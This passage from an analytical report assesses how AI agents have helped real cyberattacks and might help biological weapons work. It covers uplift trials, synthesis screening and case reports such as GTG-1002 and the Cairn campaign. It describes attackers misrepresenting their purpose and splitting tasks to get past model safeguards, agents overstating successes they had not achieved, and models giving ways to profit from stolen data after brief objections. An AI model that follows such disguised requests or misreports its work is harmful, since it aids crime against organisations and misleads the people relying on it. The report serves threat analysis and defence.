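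The Active Site trial gives this argument some support. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at a task that experts had expected to be hard for beginners. But most of the same people then failed to complete the core sequence, despite eight weeks in a well-stocked laboratory. Each skill may be learnable in weeks while the whole chain remains out of reach, because the risk of failure compounds across steps, as it does in a 32-step cyberattack where each step is 90% reliable.

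The view that expert advice alone is the danger is stronger when the attacker is a trained scientist with a laboratory. Such an attacker already has the hands-on skill and much of the equipment, and may lack only a rare specialist's judgement. In the earlier example, knowledge would then be the only stage still at 30%, and improving it could more than triple the chance of success.

The trials with trained people fit this. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level participants with the model scored almost twice as high on a written planning task as those with only the internet. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported average scores of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, in testing that involved 33 PhD-level biologists, although no plan was fully workable. Both results measure planning rather than laboratory work. The published laboratory trials have all used novices,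 who are easier to recruit but are probably not the people to worry about most.

There is also some evidence that trained people want this kind of help. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), the company took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern run substantial research programmes and routinely get around its access controls, not as evidence of an imminent threat. It also acknowledged that intent is hard to establish, because the same research can have legitimate purposes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user, and that this is no longer true.

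Materials and delivery would remain obstacles even if both kinds of skill stopped being a barrier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future version of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Doubling that risk would be very serious, but the forecast implies that they expected other obstacles to offset much of the improvement in laboratory skill.

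### Automated laboratories

The need for hands-on laboratory skill limits misuse only as long as people have to do the laboratory work themselves. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has been experimenting with systems that might do this work instead. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes "AI Scientists" connected to autonomous laboratories. The AI proposes a hypothesis and designs an experiment, the laboratory runs it, and the AI uses the results to choose the next one.

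This arrangement combines physical automation with autonomy, which usually occur separately. Laboratory robots have automated physical tasks for decades by following fixed programs, such as those for dispensing liquid. AI agents have autonomy but can't do physical work on their own. ARIA (2026) tested autonomy in a benchmark for an agent called Albert, which consists of several models with different roles. Albert has up to 24 hours to work out the hidden rules of a virtual world with three to six instruments, and one of the models decides when to stop and submit a theory.

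All of Albert's instruments are simulated. ARIA chose this to avoid the complications of connecting agents to real equipment, and it states that its virtual worlds are not real laboratories. Success there would show that an agent can decide which experiment to do next, but not that it can handle problems like a blocked tube or a spoiled sample, which require much of the hands-on skill in laboratory work.

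Even a working automated laboratory wouldn't remove every physical barrier, because somebody has to buy, supply and repair it. A laboratory that runs experiments for paying customers also has staff and owners who can ask what an experiment is for. The barrier would then depend less on the attacker's skill and more on whether those people check. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against applying their results to AI tools that connect to automated laboratories.

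Automation may also weaken controls on specialised software. Some developers withhold parts of their biological AI tools (models that predict or design biological molecules), partly to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can, withholding a tool gives less protection than its developer thinks. Agents are already good at coding, and rebuilding a tool requires no laboratory skill.

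### Approval points that the attacker can't remove

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order and the customer's identity before filling it. This check, called synthesis screening, acts as an approval point.

A supplier's check differs in two ways from the approval points in an attacker's own software. An attacker can delete the approval points with a few lines of code, but can't delete the supplier's check. Also, the person who approves an agent's next step in a cyberattack wants the attack to succeed, and the supplier does not. A careless supplier removes a barrier for everyone, while a criminal who approves every step unread loses only an occasional attempt.

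Screening also makes it harder to try again after a failure. A suspicious order may lead to questions, a refusal or an investigation, so a second attempt is less likely to succeed than the first. By contrast, an attacker whose cyber agent fails against one company can try many others the same day.

However, DNA screening protects only against what it covers. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, finds gaps in American DNA screening and in the federal rules for risky research. Bettelheim and Owens cite researchers who warned that AI design tools could make screening software less effective. DNA screening also doesn't cover chemical weapons, which depend on different supplies and controls. Nearly all of the published trials concern biology, so we can learn little from them about chemical weapons.

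Controls of this kind also work better against some attackers than others. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that recommends nine layers of defence. The analysis argues that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state, which has to be deterred instead. Outside approval points are therefore weakest against states, which can make what they can't buy. States are also among the well-resourced attackers that Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could significantly help without its safeguards.

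### Autonomy or assistance

The published evidence suggests that, for these weapons, AI assistance is currently more dangerous than AI autonomy. The largest measured gains came from models advising people on written tasks. In practice, people who can already do the physical work have the most to gain, because they need correct answers but can choose the steps themselves.

Scale also matters less here than it does for cybercriminals, for whom it is the main advantage of autonomy, or for autonomous weapons, where it is the basis of Russell's argument. Someone planning a mass-casualty attack may need to succeed only once, so human attention is rarely what limits them.

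Some experts nevertheless worry about autonomy in biology. Bettelheim and Owens quote one who says it creates "uncertainty that could be quite dangerous", and report that some would prefer specialised research tools that don't behave like agents. This concern is mostly about systems doing something nobody anticipated, which is a different problem from a person misusing them.

Autonomy could matter more for misuse at the CB-2 threshold. Rare experts are valuable partly because they can answer questions, but also because they notice which questions to ask and decide what to try when an experiment fails. A novice can't direct a model through that work because they wouldn't recognise a bad decision. If a model could make those decisions and an automated laboratory could carry them out, the novice would need neither scientific judgement nor laboratory skill. The supplier's check might then be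 the last point at which anyone asked what the work was for.

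## Case reports: attacks in which people directed the agents

Unlike the agents in the controlled cyber tests, real attackers must find their own victims, deal with the victims' defences and, if they are criminals, make money from the attack. Since 2025, AI developers and security researchers have described several campaigns in which agents did much of this work but people decided what to attack or when to go further.

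Developers and independent researchers each see only part of an attack. Developers can see what users ask their own models to do, but not what attackers do with other tools. Independent researchers mostly depend on attackers' mistakes. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Talos researchers at the technology company Cisco, describes a large collection of logs that attackers had left on machines running AI tools. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers of all skill levels appear in the logs, mostly using closed models. Careful attackers leave fewer logs, so collections like this one probably overrepresent careless attackers.

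In most of the cases below, the operators misrepresented their purpose to the model. In at least one, they also split the work so that each piece looked legitimate.

### One criminal and 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the coding agent Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic gives the ransom demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in one place and as occasionally above $500,000 in another. It doesn't say whether anyone paid.

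Claude Code searched for ways into networks, helped during live break-ins, and extracted and sorted the stolen data. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand and drafted ransom notes that mentioned details of each victim's business. This is close to what Carlini and colleagues had predicted a few months earlier, that attacks could be cheaply tailored to each victim.

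It is harder to say who made the decisions. The attacker wrote standing instructions about which methods to prefer and which targets to put first. But Anthropic reports that the agent made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into networks and which data to take. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, however, Anthropic said that humans were "very much still in the loop" in the same case.

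These descriptions are compatible, because an agent can carry out every stage while a person directs it. But they show how easily readers can mistake a claim about who does the work for a claim about who decides. Anthropic's published examples of the agent's output are simulated, so outsiders can't count how often the attacker stepped in.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic investigated for ten days and could see only the group's use of Claude. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

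The attackers had built software that split each intrusion among several copies of Claude Code, sometimes over several days. The agents explored networks, found and tested weaknesses, and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence services. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

People chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a network to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to go further, and the final selection of data to take. Anthropic counted perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Klein described the human work in more detail in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. An operator could enter a target and click a button, but only because people had already built the software, which he called the hardest part of the system. He said the campaign was "not fully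 automatic", though he thought it would have taken a team of about ten without the system.

The approval points also let people check Claude's work. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The attackers therefore had a reason to keep people involved even if they had no wish to limit what Claude did.

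Keeping people involved seems to have slowed the campaign. The agents could make several requests per second at its peak, but Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently did nothing on a Chinese holiday. We would expect this schedule if each intrusion had to wait for somebody to approve the next stage.

### Doubts about the GTG-1002 report

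Many security researchers were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other organisations recognise the same attacker. He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. Nobody else can use those indicators to check the report.

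The attribution to China was also hard to check. The BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* noted that Anthropic had not explained it, and the Chinese embassy in the US denied involvement. Klein later mentioned the choice of targets and overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, but said he couldn't disclose everything. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own, and suggested that they wanted Anthropic to notice.

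Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Such a motive may be a reason to read Anthropic's report carefully, but it isn't evidence that the report is wrong.

Toby Murray (2025) of the University of Melbourne suggested in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that Claude's tendency to report successes it hadn't achieved might explain why the attackers breached only a handful of their 30 targets. This is plausible, but we don't know how many of the same targets a human team would have breached. If a handful means four, the success rate was about 13%. That could be quite good for espionage, particularly since Anthropic says the breached organisations included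 major technology companies and government agencies.

The estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work deserves more doubt than it usually gets. Anthropic inferred it from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. But many requests don't show that AI did a large share of the work, since ordinary hacking tools have sent rapid requests for decades. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks AI had accelerated, or how often people had to intervene. Anthropic's announcement also misstated the pace as thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

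It is also unclear what the percentage is a share of. Anthropic's full report applies it to tactical work, while its shorter announcement applies it to the whole campaign. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that Anthropic's Logan Graham told members of Congress it was a share of the human tasks an effective attack requires. If it were a share of time, people's part would be smaller than Anthropic says, since human review took about 3 to 5% of the hours in the two parts of the operation that Anthropic timed. If it included building the software, people's part could be much larger. But people had to build the software only once, so that work's share would shrink with every new target.

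Some sceptics went further and doubted that agents could do this kind of work at all. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* cites independent researchers who had found that agents couldn't yet perform multi-step tasks without human input. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can".

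### More than 600 network devices

The next large campaign relied much less on its agents. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, either one person or a small group, who apparently wanted money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 firewalls (the devices that guard the edge of a network) in over 55 countries, an average of about 15 firewalls a day.

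Amazon could study the attack in unusual detail because the attacker left plans, victims' data and the tools' source code on a publicly accessible server. The files showed that the attacker used at least two commercial AI models to write the tools, draw up step-by-step plans with estimated chances of success, and get advice when stuck inside a network. The attacker ran the tools and chose when to follow the advice. Many of the tools worked through long lists of devices automatically.

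The attacker reached so many devices because the same method worked on all of them, which was to log in through pages exposed to the internet and protected by weak passwords. AWS found no sign that the attacker had exploited flaws in the firewalls' software. The attacker then took over the central account systems of several organisations and targeted their backups, which often precedes ransomware. AWS doesn't report that any ransomware followed.

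The attacker did badly wherever a target differed from the plan. AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium and says they couldn't work out why an attempt had failed or improvise an alternative. Software updates and closed connections defeated many attempts, and the attacker usually moved on to an easier victim. AWS compares the operation to an "AI-powered assembly line for cybercrime", which seems apt because the operation, like an assembly line, worked best when its targets were alike.

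### A beginner's thousand sessions

At about the same time, another attacker with little skill left most of the work to the agents. The security research group OALABS reconstructed the campaign from more than 1,000 recovered sessions, most of them with Claude Code and some with OpenAI's Codex. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker had put the agents on someone else's server. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, copied the attacker's files and gave them to the researchers.

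The files documented breaches of at least 14 companies. They included the attacker's instructions, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning, which is much more than Anthropic had published about GTG-1002.

The attacker picked targets and set goals, often in a few vague words. Claude then researched the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, confirmed that it had access and collected data. After each success it wrote a report that included an estimate of what the data might be worth. The researchers concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical skill that the attacker seemed to lack. He was also careless enough to ask Claude to edit his CV, which gave his full name and where he lived.

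The agents objected only ten times, Claude nine times and Codex once. Most objections came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. Both models accepted the break-ins more readily, presumably because professional security testers also break into systems but have no reason to sell what they find. The attacker eventually got a list of ways to profit, including extortion, but the logs contain no evidence that he earned anything.

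OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* adds that the models were at least one generation behind the best available. The attacker was also using a copy of Claude stolen from a software developer, and he had archived several other stolen copies. Such theft removes one limit on an attacker who can run many operations at once, because someone else pays for the computing. In a later case, Anthropic found that a lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against political parties and media organisations entirely on stolen access to Claude.

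### Aur0ra

Aur0ra, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, directed its agent more closely. The Israeli security company Gambit found a server the group had exposed by mistake and recovered 28 chat sessions with Cursor, a coding assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reuters reviewed some of the data, and its story in Claims Journal reports that the hackers used the assistant to help break into at least seven firms between 8 April and 21 May 2026. The firms included a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German manufacturer of garage doors and a title insurance company in Louisiana.

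Other figures for the same campaign measure different things. Gambit found that the hackers had used the assistant against ten organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*, while Reuters considered seven breaches confirmed. A second security company, CloudSek, counted at least 20 victims of the group, whether or not the attacks involved AI.

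The hackers gave short commands, and the assistant carried out hundreds of operations and suggested what to try next. It sometimes failed to do what they asked. OODA Loop's *Ransomware operator ran Cursor Agent inside ten victim networks* compares the arrangement to a junior intruder on shift with a senior engineer on call. At least one victim's name later appeared on the site where Aur0ra publishes stolen data, which usually means the victim refused to pay.

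Eyal Sela, who directs threat intelligence at Gambit, said that the assistant "probably helps them get 30, 40, 50 percent faster". This is an expert's guess, and Reuters couldn't establish how much the break-ins depended on the assistant. But if the assistant's share of the work had taken no time, such a modest speed-up would mean, by Amdahl's formula, that people were still doing about 67 to 77% of the job. Klein's estimate for GTG-1002 would imply a speed-up closer to tenfold if a single operator had replaced the team of ten, though Anthropic doesn't say how many operators there were.

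With an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too unreliable to run a whole intrusion, but the hackers only needed it to do one small job at a time.

### How far the later cases answer the critics

The recovered sessions refute the broadest objection to the GTG-1002 report, which was that attackers couldn't get commercial agents to do such work. In these sessions, the agents carried out real intrusions, from reconnaissance to data theft, on instructions from someone who apparently couldn't have done it himself. The evidence came from the attacker's own files, so it doesn't depend on an AI developer's word.

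Anthropic's September 2026 report states that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most of the cyber operations it describes, agents carried out or coordinated the attack while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One criminal's operation attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, as many targets as GTG-1002 had. It found one approach that worked and repeated it with small changes. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

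Anthropic's report addresses some of the complaints about transparency, since it includes indicators of compromise for several cases. In July, Microsoft had also published an account of a method that one of the groups used. But Anthropic selected the most notable cases it had found, so we can't infer from them how common such attacks are.

Nothing published since has shown how often GTG-1002's operators had to intervene, and the estimate of 80 to 90% is no easier to check than it was in 2025.

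### Reach did not follow autonomy

If autonomy were the main source of danger, we might expect the campaigns whose agents had the most autonomy to have reached the most victims. The table uses Feng and colleagues' user roles, in which an operator leaves the agent the least autonomy and an approver leaves it a good deal. The role assignments are partly guesswork because the published accounts are incomplete.

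| Campaign | Nearest role of the attacker | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Consultant or approver | At least 17 organisations in a month |
| GTG-1002 | Approver | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| Network devices | Operator | More than 600 devices in 39 days |
| Recovered sessions | Consultant or approver | At least 14 companies |
| Aur0ra | Operator or collaborator | At least 7 companies in about six weeks |

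The attacker with the largest count gave the AI the least freedom, but the comparison is not entirely fair because that count is of devices rather than organisations, and some victims owned several devices. The targets were also much easier to attack than GTG-1002's. Still, the case shows that automation can let one person or a small group attack very many targets when the targets are alike, even if the AI only writes the tools and the plans.

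A high victim count can also overstate how much AI contributed to an attack. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals broke into a single software provider and took the data of about 200 of its customers. They reached so many victims by choosing a provider with many customers, which an attacker without AI could also have done.

Autonomy seems to have mattered more for depth. The attacker behind the network-device campaign and the one in the recovered sessions both had limited skill and were active within weeks of each other. The first had to carry out AI-written plans personally and got stuck when something unexpected happened. The second let the agent respond to what it found, and the agent wrote new code for the weaknesses it discovered. The two attackers had different targets and may have used models of different quality, so this is far from a controlled comparison. Still,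 the difference fits Russell's narrower claim about varied targets and the contrast between RAND's chatbot trial and its follow-up with an agent.

In all five campaigns, agents reduced the skill or labour that attackers needed, but not always for everyone involved. GTG-1002 needed experts to build the software that then let people run attacks with little effort. Anthropic now reports that publicly available software reproduces much of what those experts built, so later attackers can skip that part of the work.

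People still chose whom to attack, at least in broad terms, and still had to get paid. None of the accounts of the four criminal campaigns confirms that a victim paid. That is weak evidence of failure, since investigators who have an attacker's files or chat logs may not see the payments, but it is consistent with Herley's view that turning access into money is harder than gaining it. Lawfare reports that victims of data extortion are paying less often, and that one ransomware operation, INC/Lynx, is using AI to hack more often to compensate. Another attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected $2,000 from one company and $5,000 from another. He had broken into and extorted both companies, which ran schemes that reward people for reporting security flaws.

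## Case reports: attacks in which the agents ran unattended

In 2026, investigators also found attacks in which agents worked for hours or days with nobody directing them. People still chose the aim, paid for the computing and set up the software, and they usually decided what kind of victim to look for. "Unattended" therefore describes only part of the attack chain, and the cases differ in where that part begins and ends.

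### An agent that changed its plan and still failed

In July 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who had tried to break into more than 460 targets. That figure includes both targets that an agent running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek found and attacked by itself and targets that the attacker pursued by hand with conventional tools.

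The best record of the agent's work comes from a single session on 7 May. The attacker gave the agent a task, and Unit 42 recovered no further instructions. The agent began with a weakness in one software product and found 84 systems running it. Only one looked vulnerable, and the attack on it failed because of how its owner had configured it. The agent then compared how widely several other products were used and switched to one with about 25,000 installations in China. It sampled roughly 100 of these, checked about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions, but it couldn't get into them. By the end of the record, it hadn't broken into any of the others in the sample either.

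This was full system autonomy, since the agent chose both its next steps and its targets. A fixed script would have stopped after the first product. But the agent's ability to change plans gained the attacker nothing in this session, while the same attacker, working by hand, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

That doesn't show that the person was better at hacking than the agent, because they attacked different products and we don't know how many systems the attacker tried by hand, partly because the attacker had deleted a list of further targets. Unit 42 argues that the agent came close to succeeding, because its attacks would have worked on targets with weaker settings. The number of targets left supports this. If the sample was typical, about 750 to 1,900 of the 25,000 installations were running vulnerable versions, and the agent had tried three.

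Unit 42's claim that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes is less convincing. The agent narrowed down 25,000 systems mostly by ignoring all but 100, which a person could also have done quickly.

It is also uncertain how much the agent did unattended. Unit 42 found no later instructions in the session, but the attacker may have sent some that Unit 42 couldn't recover. The attacker did give the agent commands at some point, and one of them led to the operation's discovery, because the agent responded by making the attacker's entire working folder public, including target lists and session logs. Unit 42 blames this mistake on the agent's autonomy. That seems partly right, since the agent apparently chose which folder to share, but somebody had asked it to share files.

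### Four days in Taiwanese government systems

A more successful intrusion took place from 1 to 4 July 2026. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, agents started from a single Taiwanese government website and mapped 21 connected systems. They took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. The operation then reached Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, government IT suppliers and a government email system, though Tenable doesn't say how much the attackers obtained from each.

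Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on 13 August but did not publicly blame any state. Most of the detail comes from one company, Dream Security, which analysed an archive of the attackers' files. Paubox's *AI agents complete a four day intrusion* reports that the archive contained 1,395 files. Dream Security suspects a link to China, partly because the operators wrote in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland. Tenable thinks a contractor or a patriotic hacker is slightly more likely to be responsible than the Chinese state, and notes that no other company has confirmed a link to a Chinese state body.

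The agents chose which systems to map, which methods to try and when to move into new sectors. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, called the operation "near-autonomous rather than completely independent", because people had picked the targets, defined the objectives and assembled the system. Tenable also uses the term "near-autonomous".

The operation ran in 12 waves, and it is unclear whether a person started each one. If so, someone had about three chances a day to stop or redirect the agents. That would be some human supervision, though less than in GTG-1002, where people approved each major stage of an intrusion.

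The successful break-ins came from ordinary flaws that standard security testing could have found. The agents' most independent behaviour was to find and study technical documentation for the government's login system, which Dream Security considers a fully autonomous decision. They identified weaknesses by reviewing the sample code there, but none led to a confirmed break-in. Tenable concludes that the methods were familiar and that the agents mainly added speed, parallel work and self-direction.

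This case does not fit well with the view that removing people matters mainly in mass attacks. The operators had one main target and could presumably have supplied a few people to supervise the attack, but running it unattended seems to have made it faster. Tenable cites research by the security company Sysdig on another case, an extortion campaign in which an agent diagnosed a failed step and issued a correction within 31 seconds. An operator who had to read the error and approve the correction could easily have taken several minutes.

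### About 100 breaches for $5,000

The campaign with the most useful numbers began on 25 September 2026. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found it by searching the internet for control panels that attackers had left open. His report, *Inside Cairn* (2026), is named after Cairn, the open-source program that ran the agents. He attributes 14 of the panels, with over 1,100 attack projects, to one Chinese-speaking hacker or group.

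Reuters independently examined the hacker's activity. According to its account, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (Claims Journal, 2026), the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites by mid-October and had succeeded at more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja. Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of tokens from DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code.

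| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100 breaches ÷ 1,200 attempts | about 8% |
| Model cost per attempt | $5,000 ÷ 1,200 attempts | about $4 |
| Model cost per breach | $5,000 ÷ 100 breaches | $50 |

These results are fairly consistent with another estimate. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) puts the cost at around $5 per attack project. With 1,200 attempts, that would be about $60 per breach.

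The success rate is less certain than the cost. The final rate may be higher, because a successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours and some attacks were probably still running when Reuters counted them. It could also be lower, because the evidence for many of the breaches comes from what the agents recorded in the panels, and agents sometimes report successes they haven't achieved. SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged that they had been hit, and Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions". Cummins, an engine manufacturer, was still investigating. Most of the other victims didn't reply to Reuters.

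The $5,000 also leaves out servers, the work of setting up the system and the cost of turning access into money. A single breach that earned $5,000 would pay for all the tokens, but we don't know whether the hacker made any money. Fagerland thinks the hacker wanted to keep access to online shops and payment systems and exploit it later. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents took. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information.

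Other attackers did get valuable data. Fagerland watched one steal a large collection of credit card details. The security company Gambit had reported in September on an agent-driven campaign that breached 25 companies and took at least 600,000 card records. The thieves would still have to use or sell the cards.

### What the hacker still did

The hacker gave the agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, writes that the hacker had no more work to do after launching the agents. That may be true, but the software lets an operator add hints during an attack, so the hacker could have intervened.

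The choice of victims was also automated. A person decided what made a site worth attacking, and a fixed script then supplied the agents with shopping sites in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia that had a certain amount of traffic and could take orders. The agents worked out how to get into each one.

The second part seems to have required the agents to make some choices of their own. At one large company, they found no way in through the main public application. They searched for related systems, found one with a subtle weakness and reported getting in after hours of trial and error. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said this was not the work of an amateur. A script with a fixed order of steps would have stopped much earlier, so this supports Russell's narrower claim about varied targets.

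But the campaign may not have needed to run unattended. Suppose it covered 1,200 sites in three weeks, and a person had spent five minutes on each approval without changing the results.

| Approvals per site | Human time | Cost per breach with reviewers at $7.25 an hour | Cost per breach with reviewers at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $50 | $50 |
| One | 100 hours | $57 | $100 |
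| Five | 500 hours | $86 | $300 |

One approval per site would have taken one person about 33 hours a week, and five per site would have taken about four full-time reviewers. A lone hacker would have struggled to do that much reviewing, but a small criminal group might have managed it, and even $300 per breach could be worth paying.

At this scale, most of the saving came from automating the intrusions rather than from removing the approvals. At 23 hours each, the 100 successful intrusions alone took about 2,300 hours of machine time. A skilled person might have needed more or less time than the agents, but certainly much more than the few minutes an approval takes. With 100 times as many sites, five approvals per site would require about 400 reviewers, and the last approval point would become a serious limit.

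### Other campaigns that spread without much supervision

In August 2026, an attacker compromised systems running the same print-management software at hundreds of organisations. *The AI swarm that breached 440 PaperCut servers worldwide*, by The CyberSec Guru, summarises research by the security company GreyNoise, which found that the attacker spoke Russian and had used hundreds of agents. The campaign breached over four times as many systems as the campaign against shopping sites had breached by mid-October. The targets were alike, as were the firewalls attacked early in the year, so it is hard to tell how much the agents' ability to adapt contributed.

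Forlini reports that in October attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of the users of OpenCode, an AI coding platform, and spent their money, and that some users lost as much as $1,700. OpenCode's founder, Dax Raad, said that an autonomous model had been attacking "non-stop" for 48 hours, though a script could do that too.

### Google's first fully automated attack

On 16 November 2026, Google reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran without a human at any stage. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the AI watched for newly published security fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired, and wrote and launched attacks on systems that might still have those flaws. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and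 education.

"First" and "fully automated" have fairly narrow meanings here. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that this was the first case Google had identified in which an attacker used language models to find a flaw, write the code to exploit it, and use that code to get in. These are the early stages of an attack chain. Google also found programs for exploring a network after a break-in, but the published accounts don't establish that the attack continued unattended until the attackers had stolen something or made money. It may therefore not have been automated from end to end.

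By that standard, the agents in the September campaign also found weaknesses and broke in without a person directing them. Google's case may differ because the system involved produced new attacks from each security fix, or Google may not have counted a campaign that others had discovered. Vanderlee called Google's case the first example her team had identified, which doesn't conflict with the September campaign.

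The published accounts give no figures for victims, losses or stolen data. Vanderlee spoke of attackers gaining unauthorised access to organisations, while Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously described the system as going from a published fix to an "attempted break-in". Even if some attempts succeeded, we can't calculate a success rate or compare the harm with that of a campaign that people directed.

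People had clearly set the system up. Somebody had to obtain access keys for AI services, pay for the services or steal them, and start the system. Google named no group or state, but called the attackers Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, including a file with instructions on where to enter the keys.

The system also seems to have worked in a largely fixed order, comparing the old and new code, identifying the flaw, writing an attack and launching it. If so, it resembled a script that calls language models at least as much as an agent that picks its own steps. As we would expect on the combined view, the system behind the best-known attack without people may therefore have had rather little explicit autonomy over its plan, although the models made many judgements that nobody reviewed.

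Google doesn't present such systems as typical. In The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*, it says other attackers use agents for "discrete phases" and specific tasks during live intrusions. Otto adds that the automated tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces.

### Success rates with and without direction

Only a few campaigns have both a number of targets and a number of breaches.

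| Campaign | Human direction | Targets | Breached | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People approved the main stages | About 30 | A handful | 13%, if a handful means four |
| Unit 42's attacker, all work | Partly by hand, partly by an agent | More than 460 | 14 confirmed | About 3% |
| The same attacker's agent on 7 May | No instructions recovered after the first task | Fewer than 200, most of them checked only briefly | None confirmed | 0% |
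| Campaign from 25 September | Apparently none after launch | More than 1,200 | About 100 | About 8% |

GTG-1002's success rate looks higher than the September campaign's, but 4 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 31%. The targets were also very different, since GTG-1002 attacked major technology companies and government agencies, while the September agents attacked shopping sites, some of which may have had little connection to their owners' internal networks.

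The difference between the two unattended campaigns is also hard to interpret. In the 7 May session, the agent dismissed most systems after a quick check, whereas the successful September attacks typically took almost a day each, so what counts as an attempt differs between them. The models also differed, and four months is a long time at the pace AISI measured.

The victim totals are somewhat more informative. Among the campaigns that a person directed against varied organisations, the 2025 data extortion reached at least 17 victims in a month, and Aur0ra reached at least seven in about six weeks. The September hacker breached about 100 organisations in three weeks. Better models probably explain part of the increase, and the earlier attackers often went much deeper into each network. But the September campaign is the strongest evidence so far that unattended agents can let one person reach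 many dissimilar targets.

Much of the evidence again comes from careless attackers. Fagerland saw no obvious state activity on the panels, and he assumes state hackers know how to secure theirs. More careful attackers may be getting better results, or keeping people more involved, without anyone noticing.

### Harm that nobody asked for

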